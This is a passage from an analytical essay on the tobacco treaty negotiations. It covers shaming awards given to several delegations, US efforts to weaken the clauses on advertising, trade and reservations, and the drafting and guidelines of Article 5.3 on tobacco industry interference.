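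The United States changed less. In its May 2001 citation, the Alliance objected to US positions on tax, misleading branding and labelling. In March 2002, after INB-4, Wilkenfeld (2002), in *Tobacco Treaty Negotiations Stall As U.S. Continues Efforts to Weaken Key Provisions*, complained that the United States, with Germany and Japan, was still leading the effort to weaken the text. Capdevila (2002), in *Progress on Tobacco Treaty, Despite Powers' Opposition*, reported from the end of INB-5 that the talks had made progress on smuggling, but the headline shows that the large countries were still resisting. On 12 February 2003 Thomas Novotny, the former head of the US delegation, called his country "embarrassingly weak" on many proven measures. The weak positions he listed included those on taxes and misleading labels, which the Alliance had also criticised in 2001.

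Wilkenfeld was a leading member of the Alliance, and Novotny had left the delegation after the change of president, so neither was a neutral observer. But the negotiating positions they reported were public, and the US had not changed its position on these points after twenty-one months of criticism.

Novotny blamed the tobacco industry's influence in Congress and the White House. The Bush administration was also unusually hard to embarrass over a treaty. The *Bulletin* reprinted a passage from a 2000 article by Condoleezza Rice, who had since become national security adviser, arguing that the United States had a special role in the world and should not join every proposed convention. Officials who thought this way would not have minded being out of step with other countries in Geneva, and the US, unlike Germany, had no regional bloc waiting for it to agree.

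Shaming the Americans may still have affected other delegations. On the day of the joint rebuke with China, Infact and its partners released *Cowboy Diplomacy*, a report arguing that the US often waters down treaties and then fails to ratify them. Delegates who believed this had less reason to make concessions to Washington, and the US did not ratify the tobacco treaty. The direct evidence for an effect on other delegations comes from participants, such as the Thai delegate who remembered the Americans falling silent after the protest at INB-6. A better test would compare governments that were rebuked with governments that took the same position but were not. Germany and the United States cannot be compared this way because the Alliance criticised both.

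### A Senate inquiry in the Philippines

Exposure at home is clearest in the later case of the Philippines, which had already received Dirty Ashtrays in 2010 and 2012. When its delegation defended the tobacco industry's position at COP9 in 2021, the country's own Department of Health disowned the remarks in a statement. The delegation received another Dirty Ashtray at COP10 in Panama, the country's fifth according to The Philippine Star's *5th time Philippines gets Dirty Ashtray award* (2024). Two former health secretaries criticised the delegation in the article, and one, Esperanza Cabral, called the award a wake-up call.

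The Senate then held a public hearing. According to a column in BusinessWorld, the Department of Health told the senators that it hoped to lead future delegations and formulate "a healthy national position". The award had given the department a chance to ask publicly for control of the country's tobacco diplomacy.

According to The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations*, documents from a government inquiry showed that the delegates whom the Alliance shamed had been following instructions. An official responsible for carrying out President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s agenda had said that the delegation could not support "any measure" that would harm tobacco growers or the industry. The Department of Agriculture had advised against proposed guidelines on advertising because they might reduce demand for tobacco.

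At the hearing, a senior official from the president's office read out a note from Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, who had chaired one of the two main committees at COP10. She thanked the Philippine delegation for helping to reach consensus on one agenda item, the Inquirer reported in *Committee A chair hails PH's 'collaborative spirit' at COP10*. Her note did not concern the award, but it suggests that a delegation can receive a Dirty Ashtray and keep the goodwill of at least some of the people it negotiates with.

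The rebuke did not obviously change who represented the country. VERA Files' *Tobacco industry friendly officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* found two former senior officials of the National Tobacco Administration on the delegation to COP11, alongside several staff from the Department of Health. The 2024 award, one sentence in a newsletter, led to a public argument and helped bring the government's reasoning into the open. But growers and their allies in government kept their influence over policy despite five awards over fourteen years.

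### Mexico, New Zealand and COP11

The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control gave Mexico an Orchid Award for "one of the most powerful and uncompromising statements against the tobacco industry" at COP11, held in Geneva in November 2025. The Mexican delegate told the other Parties to stop moving commas and start acting, accused the industry of infiltrating ministries and civil society groups, and called for common legal standards, saying that many governments give in to the companies after a change of power. Action on Smoking and Health's *Mexico Wins Orchid Award from Global Alliance for Tobacco Control* reprints the speech and the citation of 18 November.

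The Alliance thought New Zealand fitted that last description. A law passed there in 2022 would have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the number of shops selling tobacco by about 90%, and banned sales to anyone born after 2008. A coalition that took office in late 2023 repealed these measures in February 2024, before they took effect. In its citation, the Alliance accused the government of presenting its policy as a success when it had "reversed world-leading reforms" and "sabotaged Indigenous tobacco-free aspirations". The Alliance also mentioned "alarming vaping rates among young people" and New Zealand's fall from 2nd to 53rd in an index of tobacco industry interference, and said that the industry was using the repeal to promote bad policy in other countries.

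The critics replied by citing smoking rates. Tobacco Reporter's *GATC Awards at COP11 Draw Criticism* gives 6.8% for New Zealand, the fifth-lowest rate in the world, and 15.4% for Mexico. New Zealand also has plain packaging, and a packet of cigarettes there costs almost NZ$50 (about US$28). Filter's *"Ugly" COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* puts New Zealand's rate a little over a decade earlier at 16.4%. CAPHRA, a coalition of harm-reduction groups in Asia and the Pacific, attributes the recent fall to regulated vaping and complains that Mexico won its Orchid for "rhetoric rather than measurable impact".

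Parts of the comparison are unreliable. New Zealand's 6.8% counts only adults who smoke daily, so the gap with Mexico is smaller than it looks if the Mexican figure includes occasional smokers. Tobacco Reporter also puts the average Mexican packet at $0.70, which must be wrong, since the main legal brands cost several dollars. New Zealand's low rate and steep decline are still real.

They do not answer the Alliance's main charge, that the government had dropped measures that would have lowered smoking further. Mary Assunta, the interference index's main author, said that researchers had predicted large, rapid and equitable falls in smoking under the repealed law. No country had tried such a policy, and the repeal means the prediction will not be tested in New Zealand.

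The Alliance's case on vaping was weaker, because its citation left out that youth vaping was falling, though the level may still be alarming. The *News* page of ASH NZ, a New Zealand anti-smoking charity, carries reports from December 2025 of a survey of more than 30,000 Year 10 pupils (aged about 14 or 15), which found that youth vaping had halved within two years. These reports came out just after COP11, but a critic quoted in Tobacco Reporter had already pointed to three years of decline.

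The index was not a second, independent judgement either. Assunta had sat on the Alliance's steering committee during the treaty negotiations. Bloomberg Philanthropies pays for the index, and Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank, says that Bloomberg Philanthropies funds the Alliance too. A later study did find that some New Zealand politicians were unaware of their obligations under the treaty, as *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, 2026) reports. But the index measures how governments deal with the industry, so a fall in the ranking is not direct evidence of how many people smoke.

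Several of the critics have industry connections. Tobacco Reporter is a trade magazine. Tobacco companies, including British American Tobacco, have funded the IEA. Filter's publisher, the Influence Foundation, has taken grants from Philip Morris International. Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the industry, reports in *Interference around COP 10 & MOP 3* that the foundation also declared travel money from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group with a staff member who wrote articles for Filter attacking WHO.

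These links are a reason to check the critics' figures, and most of the New Zealand ones are accurate. Some people who have spent their careers fighting tobacco also support the critics' view of vaping. CAPHRA cites Ruth Bonita, a New Zealand epidemiologist who thinks vaping has helped people to quit and narrowed the gap between Māori and other smokers. She wants vapes to stay affordable and tobacco taxes to stay high. Robert Beaglehole, a former WHO official, argued in an article for ASH NZ that the country should celebrate its progress. Janet Hoek, the Otago professor who welcomed the award, called the same record a "national shame".

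CAPHRA is right that the Alliance judged the two countries by different standards. Mexico won for what it said at the meeting, and its smoking rate was not considered. New Zealand's citation began with its conduct at the meeting but relied mainly on what it had done at home. Such inconsistency is natural in a prize that began as a comment on the previous day's debate. The awards were never designed to rank countries by how well they control tobacco, but readers who see only the headline will take them that way.

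The rebuke has had no visible effect on New Zealand's policy so far. In August 2026 the responsible minister, Casey Costello, announced that the volume of tobacco sold had fallen by more than 20% in 2025, but warned that part of the fall might be due to smokers switching to black-market cigarettes. Xinhua's *Tobacco sales continue to fall in New Zealand* (2026) lists her government's priorities, which do not include restoring the repealed measures: cracking down on illegal sales, stopping young people from starting to smoke and helping smokers to quit.

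## What the Alliance won and lost in the treaty text

The treaty's wording is a firmer basis for judging the Alliance than participants' memories. Governments fought over three points in particular: a ban on tobacco advertising, the priority of health over trade rules, and a country's right to join the treaty while opting out of parts of it. The Alliance got most of what it wanted on advertising and very little on trade. The treaty forbids opt-outs, as the campaigners wanted, but their lobbying may have had little to do with that.

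### The advertising ban

The Alliance wanted every country to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. Partial bans tend to work poorly because companies move their money to whatever is still legal, such as concert sponsorship when television advertising is banned. The World Bank agreed and told delegates in October 2002 that a total ban was essential.

The US delegation never supported a total advertising ban, even under President Clinton. Yeoman (2003), in *Secondhand Diplomacy*, reports that it originally wanted to prohibit only advertising that might appeal to children, though it also backed tobacco taxes and smoke-free public places. Late one evening in May 2001, during INB-2, William Steiger, the new director of the US Office of Global Health Affairs, called Thomas Novotny at his hotel in Geneva. Novotny, who still led the delegation, says he had to give up any agreement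 on restricting advertising, any support for taxes and any policy on secondhand smoke. Steiger also told him to oppose a ban on terms like "light" and "mild". The delegation had already presented its positions to the other governments and had to reverse them "almost in mid-sentence".

Six weeks earlier, Philip Morris had sent the administration a 32-page letter listing 11 provisions it wanted removed from the treaty. The company gave nearly $58,000 to the Republican Party a week before Novotny received his orders. From then on, the delegation argued for 10 of the 11 deletions. Mark Berlind, the company's legislative counsel, acknowledged two or three meetings with officials but called the timing of the donation a coincidence. Washingtonian magazine reports that Karl Rove, a senior adviser to President Bush, had been a paid consultant to Philip Morris until 1996.

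The donation probably matters least, since $58,000 is a small sum for a national party. The match between the letter and the delegation's new position is harder to dismiss. An administration that disliked taxes and regulation might have opposed many of the same provisions anyway, but it would be surprising if it had arrived at 10 of the 11 by itself.

By October 2002 the delegation was using the US Constitution as its grounds for opposing an advertising ban. Kenneth Bernard, Novotny's successor, called the ban "an absolute red line" and said the United States could not join a treaty that contained one. The legal problem was real, because in June 2001 the Supreme Court had struck down several restrictions on tobacco advertising in Massachusetts, partly on free-speech grounds. Germany and Japan also argued that a total ban would conflict with their constitutions.

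Ireland, speaking for 24 countries that included Britain, France and Sweden, proposed a compromise under which advertising would be banned totally, but countries with constitutional limits could adopt weaker restrictions. (Denmark held the EU presidency and would normally have spoken for the whole bloc, so Ireland probably spoke instead to bypass Germany.) The US delegation rejected the compromise. Wilkenfeld (2002) pointed out in *U.S. Continues Obstructionist Behavior As Negotiations Resume on Proposed Tobacco Treaty* that a ban with this exception would have had no practical effect on the United States. The First Amendment limits what Congress can do to American advertisers, but it gives no reason to stop countries such as Thailand or Nigeria from banning cigarette billboards.

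A government might still dislike having to keep invoking an exception. Other countries could dispute how far its constitution prevented a ban, and campaigners at home could cite the treaty as a standard it had failed to meet. But the United States was also the world's largest exporter of cigarettes, and its companies had much more to lose from bans abroad than from an awkward exception at home.

Article 13 of the final treaty is essentially the compromise that the Americans had refused. It requires each Party to impose a comprehensive advertising ban within five years, "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". A Party that cannot impose a full ban must meet minimum requirements, such as prohibiting misleading advertisements and requiring health warnings on the rest. The definition of advertising covers anything with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting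 tobacco, so a company cannot escape a ban by putting its brand on clothing.

This was a clear defeat for the US delegation. For the Alliance it was close to a complete victory, since one of its own leaders had been defending the constitutional exception four months before the final text. The clause is weak because no court or committee decides whether a constitution really prevents a country from complying. The exception brought Germany and Japan into the treaty, but it also let them delay carrying it out. Germany's five-year deadline passed in 2010, but it allowed cigarette billboards until 2022. Japan has relied largely on a voluntary code run by the industry.

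### Health and trade

Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids lists the four parts of the chair's text that the Alliance most wanted to strengthen. Conflicts between trade and public health came first, ahead of packaging and labelling. The campaigners feared that a country that obeyed the tobacco treaty might be sued for breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

Thailand had already had this experience in 1990, when the United States challenged its ban on imported cigarettes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO. The panel ruled against the ban because Thailand still sold cigarettes made by its own state monopoly. But it also said that Thailand could prohibit all cigarette advertising if it treated domestic and foreign brands alike. From INB-2 onwards, the Thai delegate, Hatai Chitanondh, proposed wording that put health above trade, so that a tobacco measure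 would have prevailed over a trade agreement if the two conflicted.

Opponents wanted the treaty to leave trade out or to require that tobacco measures respect existing trade obligations. The cigarette companies supplied them with arguments. According to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, the companies and the German cigarette manufacturers' association commissioned several legal analyses to support the claim that the draft conflicted with WTO rules. Lawyer–client privilege still keeps most of these analyses secret. A 2002 joint report by the WTO and WHO found none of the proposed measures "inherently WTO-inconsistent".

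The joint report weakened the industry's case but did little to help the Alliance. If the treaty's measures were compatible with WTO rules, it was less obvious why health needed a special priority. Campaigners who wanted a priority clause had to argue, as Philip Morris did, that a serious conflict was possible.

*International trade versus public health during the FCTC negotiations, 1999-2003* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2011) is the main study of this dispute, and draws on interviews, negotiating documents and company files. It found that the opponents included governments that generally wanted a strong treaty. Some of these governments worried about "disguised protectionism", in which a country with its own tobacco monopoly could keep out foreign cigarettes in the name of health, as Thailand had tried to do. They also worried that if a tobacco treaty could release governments from earlier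 trade commitments, later treaties on other subjects could too.

Health advocates also disagreed among themselves. Some believed that health would win future disputes even without a clause on trade, and on that basis negotiators agreed to drop any explicit mention of it. The treaty addresses the priority of health only in the opening line of its preamble, where the Parties declare themselves "determined to give priority to their right to protect public health". A preamble can guide a court in interpreting a treaty, but it creates no obligation, and this line does not cover conflicts between the treaty and trade agreements.

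Ross Hammond, the second author, headed the Alliance's lobbying committee during the negotiations and took part in the discussions about trade, so he was studying a campaign he had helped to run. This makes the study's findings about the campaign's failure more credible, because he had little reason to invent a split among his colleagues. The split also casts doubt on Judith Wilkenfeld's description of an alliance working on "total consensus". Hammond's involvement is more likely to have influenced the recommendation that health groups press the COP to clarify the issue, which continues an argument his side had lost.

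The Alliance gained something from the compromise, which also removed the wording that would have subordinated tobacco measures to trade rules. Later cases suggest the optimists were mostly right. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld Australia's plain packaging law in 2020, after an eight-year dispute. In 2012, however, it ruled against an American ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, because the ban exempted menthol cigarettes, which were made mostly in the United States. A clause putting health first might have protected a discriminatory measure like this one, which is roughly what the doubters had feared. *Trade agreements and tobacco control policy* notes that critics still consider the treaty slow and insufficient on the movement of tobacco itself.

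### Opting out of individual clauses

A reservation is a country's statement, made when it joins a treaty, that a particular clause will not bind it. Article 30 of the tobacco treaty forbids reservations. The American Society of International Law's *Reservations to Treaties and United States Practice* explains that, under the traditional rule, a country that attaches a forbidden reservation cannot join unless every other party accepts the reservation.

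The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the climate convention of 1992 had already banned reservations, and the United States had ratified both. The drafters of the tobacco treaty may well have copied the clause along with the framework form. But the tobacco treaty called for more specific changes to domestic law, so the clause had a greater effect there.

At the end of April 2003, eight weeks after governments had agreed on the treaty text, the US sent them a diplomatic note asking for support in reopening it. Its proposal would have let any country opt out of any substantive provision. *Adoption of Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2003) cites a Washington Post article in which a health department spokesman said the main concern was that the treaty might be unconstitutional, for instance by interfering with free speech.

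The United States also had a practical reason to want reservations. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, and the Senate often attaches reservations as a condition of its consent. The constitutional exception in Article 13 covers only advertising, but health warnings raise a similar problem because American courts also limit the government's power to make companies print messages they object to. When Congress ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packets in 2009, tobacco companies sued and delayed them for years. The treaty's clause on warnings does refer to "national law", but a cautious government lawyer might have wanted something clearer.

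Wilkenfeld (2003), in *U.S. Move to Gut Tobacco Treaty Would Benefit Only the Tobacco Industry*, replied that governments had already debated and settled these questions. She thought a right to opt out would let the industry renegotiate the treaty one country at a time, by lobbying each government to drop the clauses the industry disliked. In her view, the US should step aside if it could not sign the text as it stood. Her objection is convincing, because the US could have asked for a narrow exception to protect its own constitution but instead asked for one that every country could use for any purpose.

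Article 30 banned reservations, so governments had to accept the whole treaty or stay out. The ban may also have appealed to the health officials who, in Jacob's account, hoped to use the treaty against their own governments. Without the ban, a finance ministry that could not block the treaty might have been able to insist on a reservation to the most expensive clause.

The other governments did not reopen the text. On 18 May 2003, three days before the vote, the US announced that it would support the treaty after all. When reporters asked why, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said "someday I will tell you". Multinational Monitor guesses that either NGO lobbying had worked or the tobacco industry had seen the political advantage of supporting a treaty without ratifying it. *Adoption of Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* mentions the possibility that the US wanted to attend a preparatory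 meeting on cigarette smuggling, which was open only to countries that had voted for the treaty.

Thompson signed the treaty in May 2004. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had warned that a signature without ratification would be "little more than a public relations gesture", and so far it has been right, because the United States has not ratified the treaty. Article 30's ban on reservations is a weak explanation for this, since the Senate has also failed to approve the UN conventions on women's and children's rights, which permit reservations. A right to make reservations would also not have satisfied critics such as the libertarian Cato Institute, which argued that the federal government had no business dictating private consumption choices and should not hand such matters to WHO.

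Other countries therefore gave up very little by refusing the American request. If they had granted it, the treaty would probably have been weaker and the United States still would not have ratified it. The campaigners understood this earlier than many governments did. In March 2003 Hammond was already accusing the Americans of trying to weaken a treaty they did not intend to sign. The United States did sign, but its signature has not committed it to any of the treaty's measures.

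### What made the treaty strong?

Participants in the negotiations and scholars who have studied them offer four main explanations for the treaty's strength: pressure from NGOs; the solidarity of African, Asian and Pacific states; Gro Harlem Brundtland's leadership of WHO; and the example of countries that already had strict laws. All four could help explain the treaty as a whole. Comparing the advertising and trade clauses narrows down the explanations, because the results were so different.

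NGO pressure cannot have been enough by itself. The Alliance campaigned on both advertising and trade and, if anything, put trade first, yet it won a binding duty on advertising and only a line in the preamble on trade. The difference was how many governments supported it. The developing countries and most of Europe supported a total advertising ban, and the opponents were few and easy to identify. On trade, the Alliance lost some of its usual government allies. The comparison is imperfect because the Alliance was also divided on trade and may have lobbied less effectively as a result.

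Solidarity among the poorer states is a plausible explanation for the advertising clause. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Treaty Negotiations Make…* credits countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East with keeping strong proposals alive at INB-3, in November 2001, against American opposition. Hatai remembered colleagues telling him that "although we are small, they are outnumbered by us". Their numbers put pressure on the few governments holding out, but were not enough to put health above trade once governments outside the American camp had their own objections.

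These states worked so closely with the NGOs that it is hard to tell from the final wording whether the campaigners persuaded them or only equipped them to argue for what they already wanted. In a statement quoted by Lee and colleagues, campaigners said that developing countries "formed a strong alliance with NGOs and championed our positions". The closest thing to evidence of persuasion is the campaigners' own account of their briefings for African delegates.

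Brundtland's leadership better explains why the treaty exists than what it contains. The proposal was years old when she took office, and *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* credits her with making it a reality. Success did not depend on her alone, however. The same history says that successful lawsuits against the American industry and new estimates of deaths from smoking encouraged her to act. Several countries were also reluctant to start negotiating on the basis of studies by WHO's staff, so the Assembly set up the technical working group, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2020).

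She led WHO throughout the negotiations, so her leadership cannot explain why one clause came out stronger than another. She also may not always have pushed for the strongest text. Stanton Glantz discloses in the trade study that he met her to argue that there was no need to weaken the treaty to improve the chances of American ratification. He presumably thought that she, or people around her, might be considering weakening it.

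The example set by countries with strict laws explains the pattern of wins and losses surprisingly well. Several countries had already banned tobacco advertising, so the industry could hardly claim that a ban was impossible. Brazil's delegates urged other governments to include measures like Brazil's packaging rules in the treaty, and the final text contains similar ones. But no country could offer a working example of a rule that put health above trade, because a government cannot change its trade obligations by passing a law at home.

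But the countries that set the example also led the negotiations. Thailand had an advertising ban, spoke for the developing countries and worked with the Alliance. Brazil had strict laws and chaired the talks. Marten and Smith suggest that both saw the treaty as a way to consolidate their progress at home and extend their influence abroad. Their laws or their diplomats may have persuaded other governments, and the two influences are almost impossible to separate.

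On this evidence, any strong clause needed a broad coalition of governments, and the Alliance could not create such a coalition at will. It may still have made the coalition on advertising larger or more stubborn. Without Brundtland, the negotiations probably would not have begun when they did.

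## How Article 5.3 was written and what its guidelines ask

Article 5.3 is a single sentence about protecting tobacco policy from the tobacco industry's interests, and negotiators spent far less time on it than on advertising and trade. It does not mention meetings, donations or delegations. The detailed advice that people now associate with it comes from guidelines that the Parties adopted in 2008, five years after the treaty.

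### Why governments wanted the clause

Brundtland had ordered an inquiry into the companies' infiltration of WHO. Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's federal public health office, chaired its committee of four experts, who worked mainly from internal company documents. The committee reported in the summer of 2000, shortly before the first negotiating session.

The Zeltner report found that tobacco companies had regarded WHO as one of their chief enemies and had spent years trying to weaken its work on tobacco. They tried to get its budget cut, turn other UN agencies against it, and persuade developing countries that smoking was a rich-country concern. Philip Morris led a campaign to discredit a study of secondhand smoke by WHO's cancer research agency. Some companies paid consultants who held positions at WHO. The committee could not measure the effect of these efforts, but it thought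 the harm had probably been significant.

Officials can discount what a visitor says if they know the visitor works for a cigarette company. Much of the influence the committee described was covert, so people at WHO often had no chance to do that. Governments first tried disclosure, the obvious remedy for hidden influence.

In May 2001 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on transparency in tobacco control. It urged governments to be aware of links between the tobacco industry and members of their own delegations, and asked WHO to keep them informed of what the companies were doing. It did not tell governments to stop meeting the companies. The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2008) begin with the resolution's charge that the industry had acted with "the express intention of subverting the role of governments and of WHO". The treaty's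 preamble similarly refers to the need to be "alert to any efforts by the tobacco industry" to undermine tobacco control.

WHO had already limited tobacco companies' role in the treaty talks. On 12 and 13 October 2000, just before INB-1, it held public hearings in Geneva, where tobacco companies, growers and health groups spoke, and it received more than 500 written submissions. After that the companies had no formal role, though they could still lobby governments and individual delegates. Some delegations also included people with a direct interest in selling cigarettes. China's included officials from its State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the industry and runs the state cigarette company.

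WHO could decide who spoke at its own meetings, but governments make most tobacco policy at home. According to its own files, British American Tobacco drafted rules on tobacco growing that Kenya's government brought into force in 1994. The rules helped the company against a local competitor. Preventing that kind of influence would take a duty on national governments, not just the exclusion of companies from the Geneva talks.

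### From "interference" to "vested interests"

According to the second chair's account in a WHO document, the working groups' co-chairs merged governments' proposals with the first chair's draft of the treaty at INB-2, and the groups revised the result at INB-3. INB-4 then asked the second chair for a new draft. Seixas Corrêa (2002) told governments in a letter that he had compiled it from the earlier drafts and any proposals they had sent him by 15 May.

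His text of July 2002 contained the forerunner of Article 5.3. Jacob, the former US negotiator, quotes it as requiring Parties to "avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry" when they set and carry out public health policies, but his footnote cites the guidelines, which do not contain this wording. India Environment Portal's *Towards global tobacco control* (August 2002) has "undue interference" instead, so the exact adjective is uncertain. With either adjective, the draft required governments to avoid a bad kind of interference, which left open the possibility that some industry influence was acceptable.

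Seixas Corrêa issued a revised text in January 2003 (Raghavan, *Seixas Correa tables new chair's text on tobacco treaty*), and governments agreed on the final treaty at INB-6 six weeks later. Under the adopted Article 5.3, Parties that set and implement tobacco control policies "shall act to protect" them from the tobacco industry's "commercial and other vested interests", and are to do so "in accordance with national law".

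Jacob writes that many delegations had found the earlier version too strong, especially those whose constitutions give everyone with a lawful interest a right to take part in government. He describes the final wording as softer. This fits the general direction of the drafts. Wilkenfeld (2003), in *New Draft Text for International Tobacco Treaty Bows to U.S.*, called the January text as a whole "a disappointing step backwards".

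Several of the changes weakened the clause. A duty to "avoid" interference sounds like a duty to succeed, whereas a duty to "act to protect" a policy requires only that a government do something suitable. The final clause also covers only tobacco control, while the draft Jacob quotes covered public health policies in general. The reference to national law let governments cite that law as a limit on their duty.

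Jacob also counts the removal of "harmful" and "interference" as softening, but he is probably wrong about that. To act against a company under the draft, a government would have had to decide that the company had interfered and that the interference was harmful. The final clause refers to the industry's interests, which exist regardless of misconduct, so a government can take precautions against a company that has done nothing improper. The guidelines depend heavily on this difference, because most of their advice applies before there is any evidence of wrongdoing.

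The limit of "national law" is looser than the constitutional exception in the advertising clause because it includes ordinary statutes. A government with a law that obliges ministries to consult affected businesses could reasonably continue to consult tobacco companies, and the article does not clearly require it to amend that law. But a government that took no protective steps could hardly claim to be acting in accordance with national law.

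### Did the negotiators mean to exclude the industry?

Jacob says that no delegation ever suggested reading Article 5.3 as a general ban on the industry's participation in policymaking, and that governments would never have adopted such a ban. He wrote this in the 2018 article that the Reason Foundation supported, which argues against how campaigners and the treaty's secretariat were using the clause. His evidence is his own memory and the lack of contrary statements in the negotiating records. He also found that governments never held a separate working session on the clause.

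This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because governments did much of their bargaining in informal meetings, and a delegation that hoped to use the clause broadly had no reason to announce it. Jacob also says that negotiators amended the wording a handful of times, so at least some of them must have cared about it. Still, the adopted sentence supports him, because governments that wanted to keep companies out of policymaking could have written that and did not.

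Article 5.3 places a duty on governments and does not prohibit companies from doing anything. Corporate Accountability, formerly Infact, nevertheless describes it as a prohibition on the industry in a 2023 leaflet, *Parties should submit Declaration of Interest forms to protect against industry interference*. In its *Article 5.3 flyer*, the group also claims that it and its allies "advocated for and secured" the article.

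The campaigners had wanted exclusion, and the Alliance had asked for it at the first session. The idea had therefore probably occurred to the negotiators, but it also helps Jacob's argument about the text, because governments knew what the campaigners wanted and agreed on a vaguer sentence.

Other parts of the treaty come closer to the campaigners' position. Article 12 asks Parties to promote the participation of public bodies, private bodies and NGOs "not affiliated with the tobacco industry" in tobacco control programmes. Negotiators who wrote that phrase were willing to treat the industry differently from other groups, but the article does not ask Parties to ban the industry from participating. The treaty is probably best read as allowing governments to exclude the industry, and giving them a reason to, without requiring it.

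### The four principles

The Parties set up a working group on Article 5.3 at COP2, in Bangkok in 2007, and adopted its guidelines at COP3, in Durban in November 2008. Jacob says there was almost no meaningful discussion at COP3, largely because the guidelines were not binding. But *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) calls the unanimous adoption a significant achievement "amid highly politicised negotiations". Both could be right if the hard bargaining took place in the working group. Jacob had left the field by then and was not present at either stage.

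The guidelines begin with four principles, the first of which is that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health policy. The stated reason is that the industry makes and promotes a product that is addictive and causes disease and death. The Zeltner report had mainly been about the companies' behaviour, which they could change. But the first principle would apply even to a completely honest cigarette company, because such a company would still earn less if fewer people smoked.

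The conflict is clearest on issues like advertising and tax. It is less obvious on smuggling, where Jacob thinks governments and companies have a common interest in tracking shipments. These interests overlap only in part. A company loses money when smugglers sell counterfeits of its brands, but it still gets paid when a wholesaler buys its genuine cigarettes and smuggles them, and it can use smuggling as an argument against higher taxes.

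The second principle is that governments should be accountable and transparent in any dealings with the industry. The third is that they should require the same of the industry and those working to further its interests. The fourth is that governments should not give tobacco companies incentives to set up or run their businesses, because their products are lethal.

### The eight groups of recommendations

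The guidelines turn these principles into 34 recommendations in eight groups.

| Group | Number | Main advice to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 2 | Inform officials and the public about the harm tobacco does, the industry's tactics and its use of front groups |
| Contact | 2 | Deal with the industry only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public whenever possible |
| Partnerships | 4 | Refuse partnerships, voluntary codes, youth education schemes, and help with drafting policy |
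| Conflicts of interest | 11 | Make officials declare and give up interests in the industry; refuse gifts; keep industry employees off policy committees and treaty delegations; ban or disclose political donations |
| Information | 5 | Make companies report on production, sales, marketing, lobbying and donations; register lobbyists; penalise false information |
| "Socially responsible" activities | 4 | Do not endorse or join them, refuse contributions, and stop companies from publicising them |
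| Preferential treatment | 3 | Give no incentives or special tax exemptions, and make no new state investments in the industry |
| State-owned companies | 3 | Treat them like private ones, and separate their management from tobacco control |

Almost a third of the recommendations concern conflicts of interest, and most of these apply to officials rather than companies. Only two limit contact with the industry, though this limit causes the most argument. A government that followed all 34 would exclude the industry from making tobacco policy, since companies could not sit on committees, draft laws or offer voluntary agreements in place of laws. It would still have some contact with companies, because it would need a good deal of information from them to enforce its rules.

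The recommendations on charity go furthest beyond the wording of Article 5.3. Jacob objects that a duty to protect tobacco policy does not obviously justify stopping a company from publicising its good works. He mentions a report in which the treaty's secretariat deplored Japan Tobacco International's work with the International Labour Organization against child labour on tobacco farms. The guidelines restrict such projects because companies use them to influence policy and because publicity for them can amount to tobacco promotion. The second reason fits better under Article 13, the advertising clause, and the guidelines refer to the separate advice on that clause. Neither reason is very strong when a company donates quietly and asks for nothing, though a ministry that comes to rely on such donations may hesitate to offend the donor.

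### Whom the guidelines cover

In government, the guidelines apply to officials, representatives and employees of any public body, from a national ministry to a town council, and to anyone acting for them. They also apply to legislatures and courts that are responsible for tobacco policy. The recommended rules on conflicts of interest cover consultants and contractors as well. A health ministry cannot carry out the guidelines by itself, because the industry may approach the ministries of finance, trade or agriculture instead.

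The boundary is less clear on the industry's side. The treaty defines the tobacco industry as manufacturers, importers and wholesale distributors, which leaves out farmers and shopkeepers. But the guidelines also apply, "as appropriate", to organisations and individuals that "work to further the interests" of the industry. This clearly covers a lobbying firm that a cigarette company pays, but it is harder to say whether it covers a farmers' union that opposes a tobacco tax for the sake of its own members. A later model policy for UN agencies, which Jacob cites, avoids the question by including growers in its definition of the industry.

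The broad wording is meant to cover front groups, which the Zeltner report had shown tobacco companies used. It also makes it possible to dismiss critics by pointing out who benefits from their criticism. A sensible government would check whether a group took money or instructions from the industry before treating it as part of the industry, but the guidelines do not set out such a test.

The guidelines apply to the whole industry "regardless of its ownership", including state-owned companies, whose representatives should not join delegations to the treaty's meetings. A government may keep its tobacco company, but it should separate the officials who manage the company from those who set tobacco control policy. This would require a major reorganisation in China, where one administration does both jobs. Japan has a milder version of the same problem because its finance ministry holds the state's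 shares in Japan Tobacco and also supervises the tobacco business.

### What is binding

Article 5.3 binds every Party because it is part of the treaty and uses the word "shall". The guidelines use "should", and Parties are "encouraged" to implement them as far as possible under their national law. The guidelines' stated purpose is to help Parties meet their obligation under Article 5.3. A country could in principle meet it another way, for instance by publishing every contact with the industry and banning industry donations while still allowing private meetings.

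Campaigners argue for a closer connection between Article 5.3 and its guidelines. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. Every Party at COP3 accepted the guidelines, so they are good evidence of the sort of action Article 5.3 calls for. But they are poor evidence that any particular measure is compulsory, because governments that agreed only to encourage a measure had not agreed that the treaty already required it.

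Jacob complains that this distinction has broken down in practice. The guidelines mention "the possibility of bringing an action to court" as a way of ensuring compliance, which is strange for a recommendation. The phrase makes little sense unless a government has first put the recommendations into its own law or its code of conduct for officials, so that a court could enforce the national rule. According to Jacob, the courts that had considered claims without such a national rule by 2018 had rejected them.

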